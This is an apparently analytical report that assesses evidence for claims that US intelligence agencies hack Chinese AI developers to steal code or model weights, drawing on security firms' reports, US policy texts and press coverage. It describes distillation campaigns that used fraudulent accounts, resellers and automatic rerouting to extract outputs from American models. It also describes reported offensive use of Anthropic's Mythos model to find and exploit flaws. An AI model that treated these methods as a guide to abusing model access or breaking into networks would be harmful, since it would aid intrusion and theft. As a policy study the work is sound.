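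AI is also a small part of the foreign espionage that Chinese companies detect. Qihoo 360 counted more than 1,300 attacks by state-backed groups on China in 2025. Government bodies made up 41% of the affected organisations, education 24% and information technology 2%. APT-C-78 was the only North American group among the ten that Qihoo 360 ranked as most active against China, and it came eighth. These figures exclude attacks that Qihoo 360 missed, and a skilled American team would be more likely than most to escape detection.

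### Mail, code and backups

The only theft these accounts of NightEagle describe is of email. Cimpanu adds that the group targeted source-code repositories and backup storage. Those targets should worry an AI developer most, because a repository may contain the code for training a model and a backup may contain copies of the model's weights. But none of the accounts mentions the group copying code or backups, or gives the amount of data it took.

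The reports therefore make claim 2, that US agencies break into AI developers' systems, more plausible. To prove it, QiAnXin would have to show that one of the victims was an AI developer and that the intruders were American. Claim 3, the theft of code and engineering secrets, has less support because it depends on reading "targeted" as "stole". The reports contain no evidence for claim 4, the theft of unreleased weights.

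Email alone could still be valuable. A year of messages from an AI developer's senior staff might reveal how many chips the company had, which training runs had failed and when it planned to release its next model.

### Other people who break into AI servers

QiAnXin has published firmer evidence of break-ins at AI research organisations, but it blames a different group, UTG-Q-015, which it describes as a Chinese-speaking team in Southeast Asia that sells hacking and intelligence services to companies and institutions there. In 2025 the team's attacks on Linux servers focused on AI. In February it exploited a ComfyUI add-on to deliver a malicious model file, and in April it broke into AI-related research servers in China and installed a backdoor.

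The April break-ins used a flaw in Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many computers. The flaw had been public since 2023. Machines running Ray may well have a model in memory or on a nearby disk, so this team could have been closer to model weights than NightEagle was when it read email. QiAnXin doesn't say what the servers contained or whether the team took anything.

A backdoor found on a Chinese laboratory's servers could therefore be the work of attackers outside the United States. The same article warns that foreign state-backed groups, which it does not name, have used unknown flaws in ComfyUI for espionage. The domain NightEagle registered suggests that it may be one of these groups.

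### The attacks on DeepSeek

DeepSeek became world-famous within days of releasing R1 in January 2025. On 27 January it restricted new registrations, blaming "large-scale malicious attacks". It did not describe the attacks or name the attackers, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks*.

Outsiders mostly saw distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send a website so much traffic that real users can't get through. The Chinese security company NSFOCUS recorded waves of these attacks, lasting 35 minutes on average, on 25, 26 and 27 January against the address through which other companies' software connects to DeepSeek's models. When DeepSeek moved to a new address, the attackers soon targeted that one too, and NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* concluded that they were probably a professional team with a plan.

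A flood keeps users out but gives the attacker no data. It also alerts the victim's engineers, so an agency with secret access to DeepSeek would have had good reason to avoid one. In theory, a flood can distract the engineers while somebody else steals files, but the companies that studied these attacks reported no such theft.

Professional attackers need not work for a state. XLab, a laboratory at QiAnXin, found that two botnets, networks of hijacked devices, had joined the attack on DeepSeek by 30 January. Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* reports XLab's view that the attackers had hired them. One of the two, HailBot, attacked more than 100 targets a day, including in mainland China, the United States, Britain and Germany, as one would expect of a service with many customers. A competitor, a blackmailer or a teenager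 could have paid for the attack.

Antiy's *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek* (2025) examined software from the HailBot and RapperBot botnets. The company's chairman, Xiao Xinguang, told the Global Times that both descend from Mirai, a program whose source code leaked in 2016, and that so many groups reuse this code that it is hard to trace who controls a given botnet. He still saw signs of American culture in RapperBot and of hostility to China in text inside HailBot. He may have been right about RapperBot, because in August 2025 US prosecutors charged a man in Oregon with running it and renting it out. The US government was therefore treating RapperBot as a criminal business and trying to shut it down.

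### American addresses

The accusation against the United States came mainly from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. According to The Star's *Cyberattack on DeepSeek, including brute-force assault, started in US* (2025), the account said that attacks on DeepSeek peaked on 27 and 28 January with a huge number of attempts to guess passwords from US internet addresses. Wang Hui, a QiAnXin expert, told the broadcaster that all the recorded addresses were American.

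On the same day XLab, part of Wang's own company, gave a different account. The headline of Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025) presents the US addresses as only some of those involved. Wang was probably talking only about the password guessing, but the broader version spread anyway. Two weeks later Jiang (2025), in *Report details onslaught of cyberattacks*, an article mostly about state-backed hackers, wrote that all the addresses led to the United States.

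As in the Harbin case, American IP addresses are weak evidence of American attackers, because people anywhere can send traffic through the many data centres, rented servers and hijacked home devices in the United States.

Password guessing is at least an attempt to get into something. But The Independent reports that the attackers were trying to crack users' credentials, and a customer's password normally opens only that customer's account and conversations. The newspaper's account also says they wanted to understand how the model worked. They hardly needed stolen passwords for that, because DeepSeek had just published R1's weights. (An employee's password would be much more useful to a spy, but nobody reported that the attackers had obtained one.)

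### An open database and other mistakes

While DeepSeek was dealing with the floods, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had misconfigured one of its databases, leaving it open to the internet. The database held millions of lines of logs, including users' chat histories and API keys, which let programs use an account, according to NSFOCUS's *The Invisible Battlefield Behind LLM Security Crisis*. ANY.RUN, another security company, thought the exposure was probably unrelated to the attacks.

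Wiz's discovery shows that strangers could have read DeepSeek's logs in January 2025, but not that anyone other than Wiz did. An agency that routinely searches the internet for open databases might have found this one, and might have valued the private conversations in it more than anything about the model. There is no sign that the database held weights. The keys might have let a thief use somebody's account, but it is unclear whether they would have helped anyone get further into the company's systems.

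This was a basic mistake by a small company that had suddenly gained a vast number of users. NSFOCUS counted five major leaks related to large language models worldwide in January and February 2025, so the problem was not unique to China.

There is little later evidence about security at Chinese AI developers, and none of it concerns a leading one. The April 2025 break-ins through Ray show that some research organisations were still running software with a flaw that had been public for well over a year. QiAnXin also kept warning customers not to connect ComfyUI to the public internet, which suggests that many of them did.

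Qihoo 360, a company that helps the Chinese government trace NSA hackers, also makes an AI assistant called Security Claw. In March 2026 the American security company DomainTools confirmed that a private encryption key for the assistant had become public. People online had said the key was in the installation file that customers downloaded. DomainTools' *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360 in Qihoo 360* (2026) found that the key matched the certificate that proves the identity of the assistant's websites. Anyone able to intercept a user's connection could therefore have posed as one of those sites, though the key would not have given them access to Qihoo 360's own servers.

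These cases count slightly against the argument in AI Frontiers that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. DeepSeek left its users' conversations exposed despite its close ties to a powerful security state. But outsiders noticed these mistakes because they were visible from the internet, and the servers that hold a developer's unreleased weights should not be. A company can be careless with its logs and still guard its weights well, and DeepSeek has had plenty of time since January 2025 to improve the security of both.

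## US policy and what officials reveal about Chinese AI developers

The US government does not deny that it spies on foreign companies. It says it does so for national security and does not pass the results to American firms for commercial gain. That rule would not stop the agencies from breaking into a Chinese AI developer's systems, but it limits what they may do with a stolen model. In June 2026, the president ordered the agencies to collect intelligence on foreign AI. Since 2025, officials have made detailed claims about Chinese developers, which may show how much the agencies can see.

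### The rule on commercial espionage

In March 2014, newspapers revealed that the NSA had broken into Huawei. Caitlin Hayden, spokeswoman for the White House's National Security Council, told The New York Times that the government did not give American companies intelligence to make them more competitive or more profitable.

President Obama had put the rule in writing two months earlier, in Presidential Policy Directive 28. The directive allowed agencies to collect foreign companies' trade secrets and private commercial information only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners and allies, not to give American companies a commercial advantage. According to a footnote, identifying breaches of trade rules or sanctions did not count as seeking such an advantage.

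President Biden replaced most of the directive in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086, which repeats the rule almost word for word. President Trump kept the order when he cancelled many of Biden's others in 2025, and it appears to still be in force. The order lists twelve permitted objectives for signals intelligence. An AI developer could fall under several of them, such as assessing foreign military capabilities or protecting against cyber threats. The president can add objectives and keep them secret. A Chinese company has no way to enforce the order, because the order's complaints procedure is open only to people from countries the attorney general has approved, and China is not one of them.

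In September 2015, Obama and Xi Jinping reached a similar understanding that neither government would carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to give companies a competitive advantage. This was a political promise, not a treaty. Rob Joyce, the former head of TAO, said in 2018 that China was breaking it, but neither side has formally withdrawn. The promise does not cover theft for military or intelligence purposes, so either government could steal the other country's model weights for those purposes without breaking it.

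### Orders to collect intelligence on foreign AI

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) ordered a review of the government's intelligence priorities within 90 days. The published purpose was defensive, to help agencies identify foreign intelligence threats to American AI. A classified annex dealt with countering adversaries' use of AI. The memorandum also classed model weights as "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make it much cheaper for others to recreate or use a model's capabilities. Officials were worried about theft from American companies, but they must have understood that a copy of a Chinese model could also be valuable.

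The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the intelligence agencies prioritise, collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. The plan called for them to work with the Department of Energy, White House staff and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) made that recommendation an order on 5 June 2026 and rescinded Biden's memorandum. It requires the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies, to prioritise "the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies, across the AI technology stack". It defines the stack to include chips, data centre storage, data pipelines, AI models and the security measures that protect them. On any ordinary reading,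 that would include unreleased weights and the defences around them, though the list was probably written to cover the whole industry and not with theft in mind.

The order's published text does not mention China or hacking. Agencies could follow it by reading research papers, recruiting engineers or buying satellite images. Any instruction about model weights would more likely be in another classified annex, which was due by early September.

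The order covers foreign AI that threatens "economic security" and "strategic competitiveness" as well as national security, which sounds close to commercial espionage. But it requires agencies to follow applicable law, so the rule in Executive Order 14086 should still apply.

Since June 2026, US agencies have had instructions to learn about foreign AI models, and they could hardly follow those instructions while ignoring DeepSeek or Alibaba. This largely settles one doubt about claim 2, which was whether the agencies had chosen to target AI developers at all. It is not evidence that they have access to those developers, because presidents may order agencies to prioritise a subject when they are unhappy with the intelligence they receive.

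### What the rule would allow with stolen weights

The rule would easily allow a government body to test a stolen model. Biden's memorandum gave the NSA's AI Security Center 120 days to develop classified tests of how much AI models could help hackers. It also told the Department of Energy to prepare facilities that could quickly take in open-weight and proprietary models for tests of nuclear risk. Those tests were meant for models that developers submitted voluntarily, but the same computers could run a stolen one. Trump's memorandum also calls for an AI test range.

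CAISI already tests Chinese models lawfully. In 2025 it evaluated several DeepSeek models, using weights that anyone could download, and found them weaker and less secure than American ones. American companies could use that result to sell their own models, although that was not the evaluation's stated purpose. If the government stole unreleased weights, it could run the same tests earlier, but it could hardly publish the results without revealing the theft.

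Planning countermeasures also fits the rule. If the Chinese army used a model to plan operations or write malware, US agencies would want to know which inputs made it fail and how to recognise its output.

Helping American developers defend themselves is harder to classify. The June memorandum told the NSA and other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, partly to protect them from "malicious distillation attacks". Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually more capable one. Suppose an agency with access to a Chinese developer's network learned which accounts the developer was using to question Anthropic's Claude. It could pass the list to Anthropic, which would close the accounts. Anthropic would gain commercially, but by protecting its own secrets rather than receiving a competitor's.

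Handing the weights themselves to an American laboratory would break the rule if the aim were to help it build a better product. But the rule depends on purpose, and the government could give a different one. The leading American laboratories also supply the armed forces and intelligence agencies. An agency might give one of them a Chinese model to study its weaknesses, and the laboratory's engineers could not easily forget what they had learned. In the June memorandum, the government also promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. An official who took that goal literally could describe almost any help to an American laboratory as national security.

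Executive Order 14086 restricts the purposes for which agencies collect trade secrets. The published rule doesn't expressly forbid an agency from sharing trade secrets it collected for a legitimate reason. The 2014 statement by Hayden, a spokeswoman, did cover sharing, but it doesn't bind anyone today.

### Whether the distinction is self-serving

Jack Goldsmith, a former Bush administration official, called the American distinction "self-serving hairsplitting" after the Huawei story broke. In *NSA Hacks Huawei*, Schneier (2014) quoted him with approval and called the US position blatant hypocrisy, but added that China was almost certainly spying through Huawei's equipment.

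It is hard to dispute that the rule is self-serving. In 2014 American companies had far more valuable secrets than Chinese ones, so a ban on commercial theft protected them more. The rule also allows spying that helps American companies indirectly. The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that the NSA had intercepted calls and faxes between Airbus and Saudi officials earlier that decade. The agency found that Airbus agents were offering bribes and told US officials, who were backing a rival bid from Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. The American companies won the contract, worth about $6 billion, though the government could say that it had exposed corruption and had not given Boeing any of Airbus's secrets.

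It is less fair to dismiss the US rule against stealing foreign technology for American companies as hairsplitting. Reading a foreign company's email to learn about bribes does less damage to its research than copying its designs for a domestic manufacturer. The published Snowden documents contain no case of the NSA giving a foreign company's technology to an American one, although journalists had strong reasons to look for one. The rule therefore probably does affect what the agencies do.

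The rule is likely to be weaker for AI than it was for aircraft or routers. The same model can write advertisements and look for flaws in a power company's software, so a secret about how to train it is both commercial and military. The rule will probably discourage the US from openly giving stolen secrets to one company, but not from spying on Chinese developers.

### What officials claim to know

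If US agencies had broken into Chinese AI developers' networks, officials might reveal it by disclosing something they could not have learned any other way. Most of their public claims could have come from other sources. The table lists the main claims and how officials could have learned each one without such access.

| Claim | Other possible sources | Detail that might point to inside access |
|---|---|---|
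| Six developers distilled American models | Logs of American developers, cloud companies and resellers | How the Chinese systems switched routes and checked answers |
| The Chinese government probably knew | Inference from the scale, informants, officials' intercepted messages | None given |
| DeepSeek trained a model on banned Nvidia chips | Smugglers, server makers, customs records, press reports | None given |
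| The chips are probably in Inner Mongolia | Satellite images, building and power records, suppliers | None given |
| DeepSeek would hide its use of the chips | Guesswork about its motives, an informant | A plan that it had not yet carried out |
| DeepSeek serves the Chinese military | Procurement notices, research papers | None given |
| DeepSeek tried to get chips through shell companies | Company registers, customs records, informants | An attempt that may have left few public traces |

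### The distillation advisory

The NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI (2026) made the most detailed claims in an advisory on distillation by Chinese developers, published on 8 September. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. They list the models each company used and describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. For example, they allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

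American companies could have supplied most of this information. AI developers keep records of the questions users ask their models, the answers and the accounts used. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers noticed as early as 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

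The government's accusations came soon after that disclosure. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) calls those responsible "China-backed", but the sentence quoted in PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* describes them only as "principally based in China". The same sentence states that the government "has information" about them but doesn't explain what kind. A State Department cable then named three companies, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*, the same three that Anthropic had named in February.

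The September advisory repeats at least one technical finding that Anthropic described in February. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory describes prompts that asked a model to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given.

Companies can also learn something about unreleased models from their logs. Anthropic said it had caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* dates Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to June 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. If that date is right, Kratsios knew something about how Moonshot was training its models before K3 came out, but that information could also have come from Anthropic's records.

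The advisory includes a few details that a single American developer would not see. The agencies write that the Chinese companies switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them, and had "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect whether a provider was deliberately giving them worse answers. Both would be features of the Chinese companies' own software. An outsider could infer the switching by comparing several providers' logs, and could infer the quality checks from recurring test questions.

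The lists of models suggest another source, resellers that offer many companies' models under various names. Moonshot's list has both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", Google's nickname for the same model, as if somebody had compiled it from resellers' menus or records. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so OpenAI's own logs would not normally show who was using it. The advisory says the Chinese companies sent requests through such resellers and through grey-market proxies called "transfer stations". An agency with access to one of these middlemen, through a legal demand, an informant or a break-in, could have seen much of the traffic without entering any AI developer's network.

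The entry on DeepSeek contains an error that counts slightly against inside access. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight came out after R1's release in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated both that year. But one of the twelve, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not come out until the end of September 2025, well after the period they give. Someone working from DeepSeek's training records would probably not have made this mistake. An official merging lists from several companies, or blurring the details to protect a source, easily could have.

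The advisory's least supported claim is that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". On the intelligence agencies' standard scale, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, if the agencies were using that scale here. The Next Web points out that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them. CyberScoop goes further than the advisory, describing the practice as "tacitly encouraged" by Beijing.

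The advisory also mentions that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write and analyse its internal software. Such assistants send parts of the user's code to their maker's servers, so MiniMax may have sent some of its own engineering secrets to the United States. US surveillance law has long allowed the government to compel American service providers to hand over foreigners' communications, so the NSA might obtain such code without hacking anyone. There is no public evidence that it has, but this would be an easier way to achieve part of claim 3 than breaking into MiniMax's systems in Shanghai.

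Beijing rejected the advisory the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. According to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026), Mao also called for the two countries to cooperate more on AI. The Chinese embassy had dismissed the April memo as "pure slander", and its spokesman Liu Chang called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of these replies addressed the specific models or dates, and none of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions. Mao also did not accuse the NSA of hacking the companies to get its information, although that accusation would have been consistent with Beijing's recent practice.

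### DeepSeek's chips and data centre

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's most advanced chips, Blackwells, which US rules bar from sale to China. The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia and that the company was expected to remove technical signs that it had used them. The official declined to say how the government knew. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) adds that the model was due as early as the following week. Deccan Herald's version of the story, under the same headline, says the model probably also relied on distillation.

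The technology publication The Information had already reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) reports that the smugglers installed the chips in data centres in countries where the chips were legal, waited for the server makers' inspections, then took the equipment apart and shipped it to China. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* adds that they preferred servers with eight chips, which are easier to move. Nvidia said it had no evidence of such "phantom data centers".

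Dealers, shippers, inspectors and customs officials would have had a chance to notice an operation like that. If journalists could find people willing to describe it, so could the CIA. A satellite could show a building, its cooling equipment and its power supply, but could not identify the chips inside. The official's use of "likely" about Inner Mongolia also suggests an inference, because someone who could read the data centre's own inventory would know where the chips were, though they might still pretend to be unsure.

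Of these statements, the prediction that DeepSeek would remove the signs is the most likely to rest on inside knowledge. It concerns a plan, which an informant or an intercepted message could reveal but customs records and satellite images could not. But the official could also have guessed it, because a company that had trained a model on smuggled chips would have good reason to keep any mention of them out of its technical report and published code. The official may also have had a motive for speaking, because Washington was arguing over Trump's decision to let Chinese companies buy the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip. Arab News reported that Nvidia declined to comment and that DeepSeek did not respond.

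If the official was right, the US government knew what hardware an unreleased Chinese model had been trained on. This useful intelligence may have come from someone close to DeepSeek, and getting it would not have required access to the network where DeepSeek keeps its weights.

### Military ties

A senior State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. The official said the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the army and its suppliers, and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls. Procurement records are often public in China, and American researchers search them routinely, so the figure probably came from open sources. The claim about shell companies is harder to check because an attempted purchase may leave no public record, but a seller or broker could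 have reported it.

Published research is another source. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* found Chinese papers that describe or propose using distilled models for surveillance and for military and cyber operations. Such papers show what the armed forces and their contractors want, and sometimes what they have built. They seldom show whether the original developer helped, because anyone, including the Chinese military, can download an open-weight model.

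Congress has seen material that the public has not. A joint report on Chinese AI models from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), dated 20 November, includes a public annex on Zhipu (Z.ai) and the Cyberspace Force, the Chinese army's cyber operations branch. That annex is at most about a page long. The report also has a classified annex, which could draw on hacked files, intercepted calls, informants or allies' intelligence.

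Officials normally remove details that might expose a source from public statements, so the claims they publish are probably ones that logs, trade records or informants could explain, even if the agencies first learned them by hacking. The statements show that the US government watches Chinese AI developers closely and sometimes learns about their models before release. In them, officials give no details that would require access to a developer's network and do not mention having unreleased weights.

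## How attack and defence have changed since the leaks

The best-documented American break-in at a Chinese company, at Huawei, happened about sixteen years ago. China has since replaced much of its foreign software and built an industry that hunts for intruders. The NSA has lost staff but gained AI models that find software flaws. Websites and apps now encrypt nearly all their traffic, far more than in 2013, so the NSA would see much less of what people write by tapping a backbone like the one at Tsinghua. That gives the agency more reason to break into the computers that store the messages.

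### Replacing foreign technology

Snowden's leaks gave Beijing a good argument for buying Chinese technology. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that the government had ordered its offices to remove foreign computers and software within three years. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal described a directive requiring state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli makers.

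When an organisation stops using American products, the NSA can no longer use the flaws it has collected in them against that organisation, or turn to an American supplier for help.

But Chinese products have flaws too, and the NSA was attacking them long ago. It had back doors for some Huawei equipment by 2008, and the Shadow Brokers' files included attacks on firewalls made by Cisco and the Chinese company Topsec. The intruders at the materials institute got in through a Chinese document system. Programs sold only in China also get less attention from security researchers, who constantly find and report flaws in Windows and Linux.

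The change is smaller for AI developers. Most of them are private companies, so the orders to government offices and state-owned companies don't cover them. They build their models with free software written largely abroad, such as PyTorch, which began at Meta. Many still prefer Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, partly because switching means rewriting much of their training software. A developer could replace its firewalls in a few months and still depend on American technology for its most valuable work.

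### Hunting for intruders

Huawei apparently did not know that the NSA was reading its email. A Chinese company that hires QiAnXin or Qihoo 360 today has a better chance of discovering such an intrusion. Investigators now detect programs that run only in a server's memory, as they did at the materials institute and in the NightEagle case.

Detection can be slow. NightEagle read one victim's mail for nearly a year, and the intruders at the National Time Service Center were active for more than two years, if the official account is right. These are only the cases that investigators solved, so the average intrusion may last longer.

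China has also changed its rules for disclosing security flaws. Since September 2021, makers of software and network equipment have had to report new flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix is ready, or share it with foreigners other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. One of the company's engineers had found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program used worldwide, and the company had told the program's maintainers before it told the ministry.

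The rule could help Chinese companies, because the government can warn them early about flaws that the NSA may already be using. But Dakota Cary, the critic of China's hacking accusations, found in a 2023 study with Kristin Del Rosso that the ministry shares the reports with the Ministry of State Security, which has its own hackers. If the security ministry keeps a flaw secret to use it abroad, Chinese companies that run the same software stay vulnerable too. Nobody outside the government knows how often it keeps flaws secret for this purpose.

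### China as a peer

Some American analysts think that the United States has lost its lead. In a 2026 commentary, *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, Nikita Shah of the Center for Strategic and International Studies cites a recent judgement by Dutch military intelligence that China is "on an even footing" with the United States in offensive operations. Shah goes further, writing that China is ahead in some areas.

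Shah's evidence is mostly about Chinese attacks. The hackers known as Salt Typhoon got so deep into American phone networks that, two years later, the US government can't say confidently that they have gone. Another group, Volt Typhoon, got into American military installations overseas. China trains hundreds of thousands of hackers, counting students and militia units, and requires its private companies to report the security flaws they find. In November 2026, the CIA and at least two other US agencies discovered a breach of unclassified information. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) reports that investigators suspect China but have not confirmed its involvement.

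Shah says little about Chinese defence, noting only that Beijing has recently emphasised "technical resilience" and treating this as a sign that it sees a need to improve. A country can be excellent at breaking into networks but poor at protecting its own. The United States has a large security industry and some of the world's best hackers, yet by Shah's account Chinese intruders are all over its infrastructure. If China is now a peer, its companies may be just as easy to enter. The assessment is therefore weak evidence that Chinese networks are safe, though it is good evidence that American ones are in danger.

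### The NSA's people

Defense One's *NSA has 2,000 fewer people now, meeting Trump-admin goal* (2025) reported that the NSA shrank by about 2,000 people in 2025. The size of its workforce is secret, but a Maryland state fact sheet put it at 39,000, which would make the cut about 5%. Some staff lost their jobs, while others resigned or took a deal to leave early on several months' pay.

The agency also went without a permanent director for almost a year. The Trump administration fired General Timothy Haugh and his deputy in April 2025. Lieutenant General William Hartman then ran both the NSA and Cyber Command until the Senate confirmed Joshua Rudd in March 2026, according to The Record's *Rudd confirmed to head NSA, Cyber Command after near year-long vacancy*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Rudd had spent his career in special operations and once held a command in Delta Force.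 The NSA's top lawyer was also forced out.

Shah's claim that the cuts since 2025 have "crippled" America's leading cyber agencies seems too strong for the NSA's hacking. Cyber Command carried out thousands of missions in 2025, though it had an acting commander for most of the year. Still, a 5% cut can do a lot of damage if skilled operators leave, and they are the people most able to find better-paid work elsewhere. The NSA already had too few operators for most of its implants in 2011, and it hasn't said how many skilled operators it has lost. Its attempt to rebuild TAO, with a reunion of former staff, suggests that it wants more operators than it has.

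### Training abroad

Export controls have pushed some Chinese AI training out of China. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips they could not get at home. DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China. The Wall Street Journal had reported that June that four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases. They planned to train a model on rented servers there and take it home.

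Training models abroad is probably the biggest change in the NSA's favour since 2013, for the Chinese companies that do it. Huawei kept its secrets in Shenzhen, among its own staff and under the protection of Chinese counter-intelligence. A developer training a model in Malaysia uses somebody else's building and has to trust the operator's technicians and the local phone company. China's Ministry of State Security has no authority there. If the operator is American, US law may also let the US government demand its help. Neither newspaper reported a break-in at these sites, and it is unclear how much training still takes place abroad.

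American products also remain common inside China. Intruders have repeatedly used Microsoft Exchange to get into Chinese companies, and the Ministry of State Security blames a flaw in foreign phones for the intrusion at the time centre.

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and switch them off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). It ordered Nvidia to explain and to hand over relevant documents.

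The regulator gives two reasons for the suspicion in its notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. It says that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was "already mature". The first reason is accurate. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* describes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location tracking in AI chips under export restrictions, but a proposal to add a feature is hardly evidence that the chips already have it.

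Nvidia replied with a flat denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that any secret way in would be "a gift to hackers". It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 NSA encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found basic flaws.

Nobody has published proof of a back door. This counts somewhat in Nvidia's favour, since Chinese laboratories had plenty of chips to take apart and the regulator would have gained a lot from publishing a discovery. Nvidia and the Chinese authorities both had business reasons for what they said. Nvidia had just ordered 300,000 H20s, and the Chinese government was asking Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent why they wanted American chips, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*.

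The alleged tracking feature would reveal where a chip was, and the alleged kill switch would stop it working, but neither would copy a model and send it out of the data centre. Ordinary mistakes in Nvidia's software are a more realistic danger. In July 2025 Wiz, the company that had found DeepSeek's open database, disclosed a flaw in an Nvidia program for sharing chips among users. On some cloud services, the flaw could have let one customer reach other customers' data and models. An intelligence agency that found such a flaw before it was fixed could exploit it without Nvidia's help.

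### AI that finds flaws

The NSA has long paid private sellers for software flaws. AI can now do much of the work of finding them. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws that the company withheld it from general release. Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access but named only 12 of them. A source told Axios that the NSA was among the unnamed ones (*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic by declaring it a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how the military could use its models.

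The NSA tested Anthropic's Mythos model on security flaws in Microsoft's software and liked its speed, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. Officials did not reveal what the model found or whether the agency already knew of the flaws.

Accounts differ on what the NSA did next. In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* adds that the model "could be" used to break into networks in China or Iran, and that it is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations. The officials who spoke to The New York Times in August described more tentative work. They said the NSA was testing the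 model's potential to hack "highly protected foreign networks", according to the article as carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) lists China among the countries whose networks the NSA used to evaluate the model. None of these reports describes a successful break-in.

Senator Mark Warner quoted Rudd as saying that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorised security test of internal networks, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The attackers may still have done very well in the test, but they probably started with advantages that the NSA would not have against a target in Hangzhou.

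The NSA's access to Anthropic's models has also been unreliable. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, and the company complied by shutting them off for every customer (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5, though the agency may have kept earlier versions. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected organisations later that month, and by late August it had lifted the restrictions that affected the NSA.

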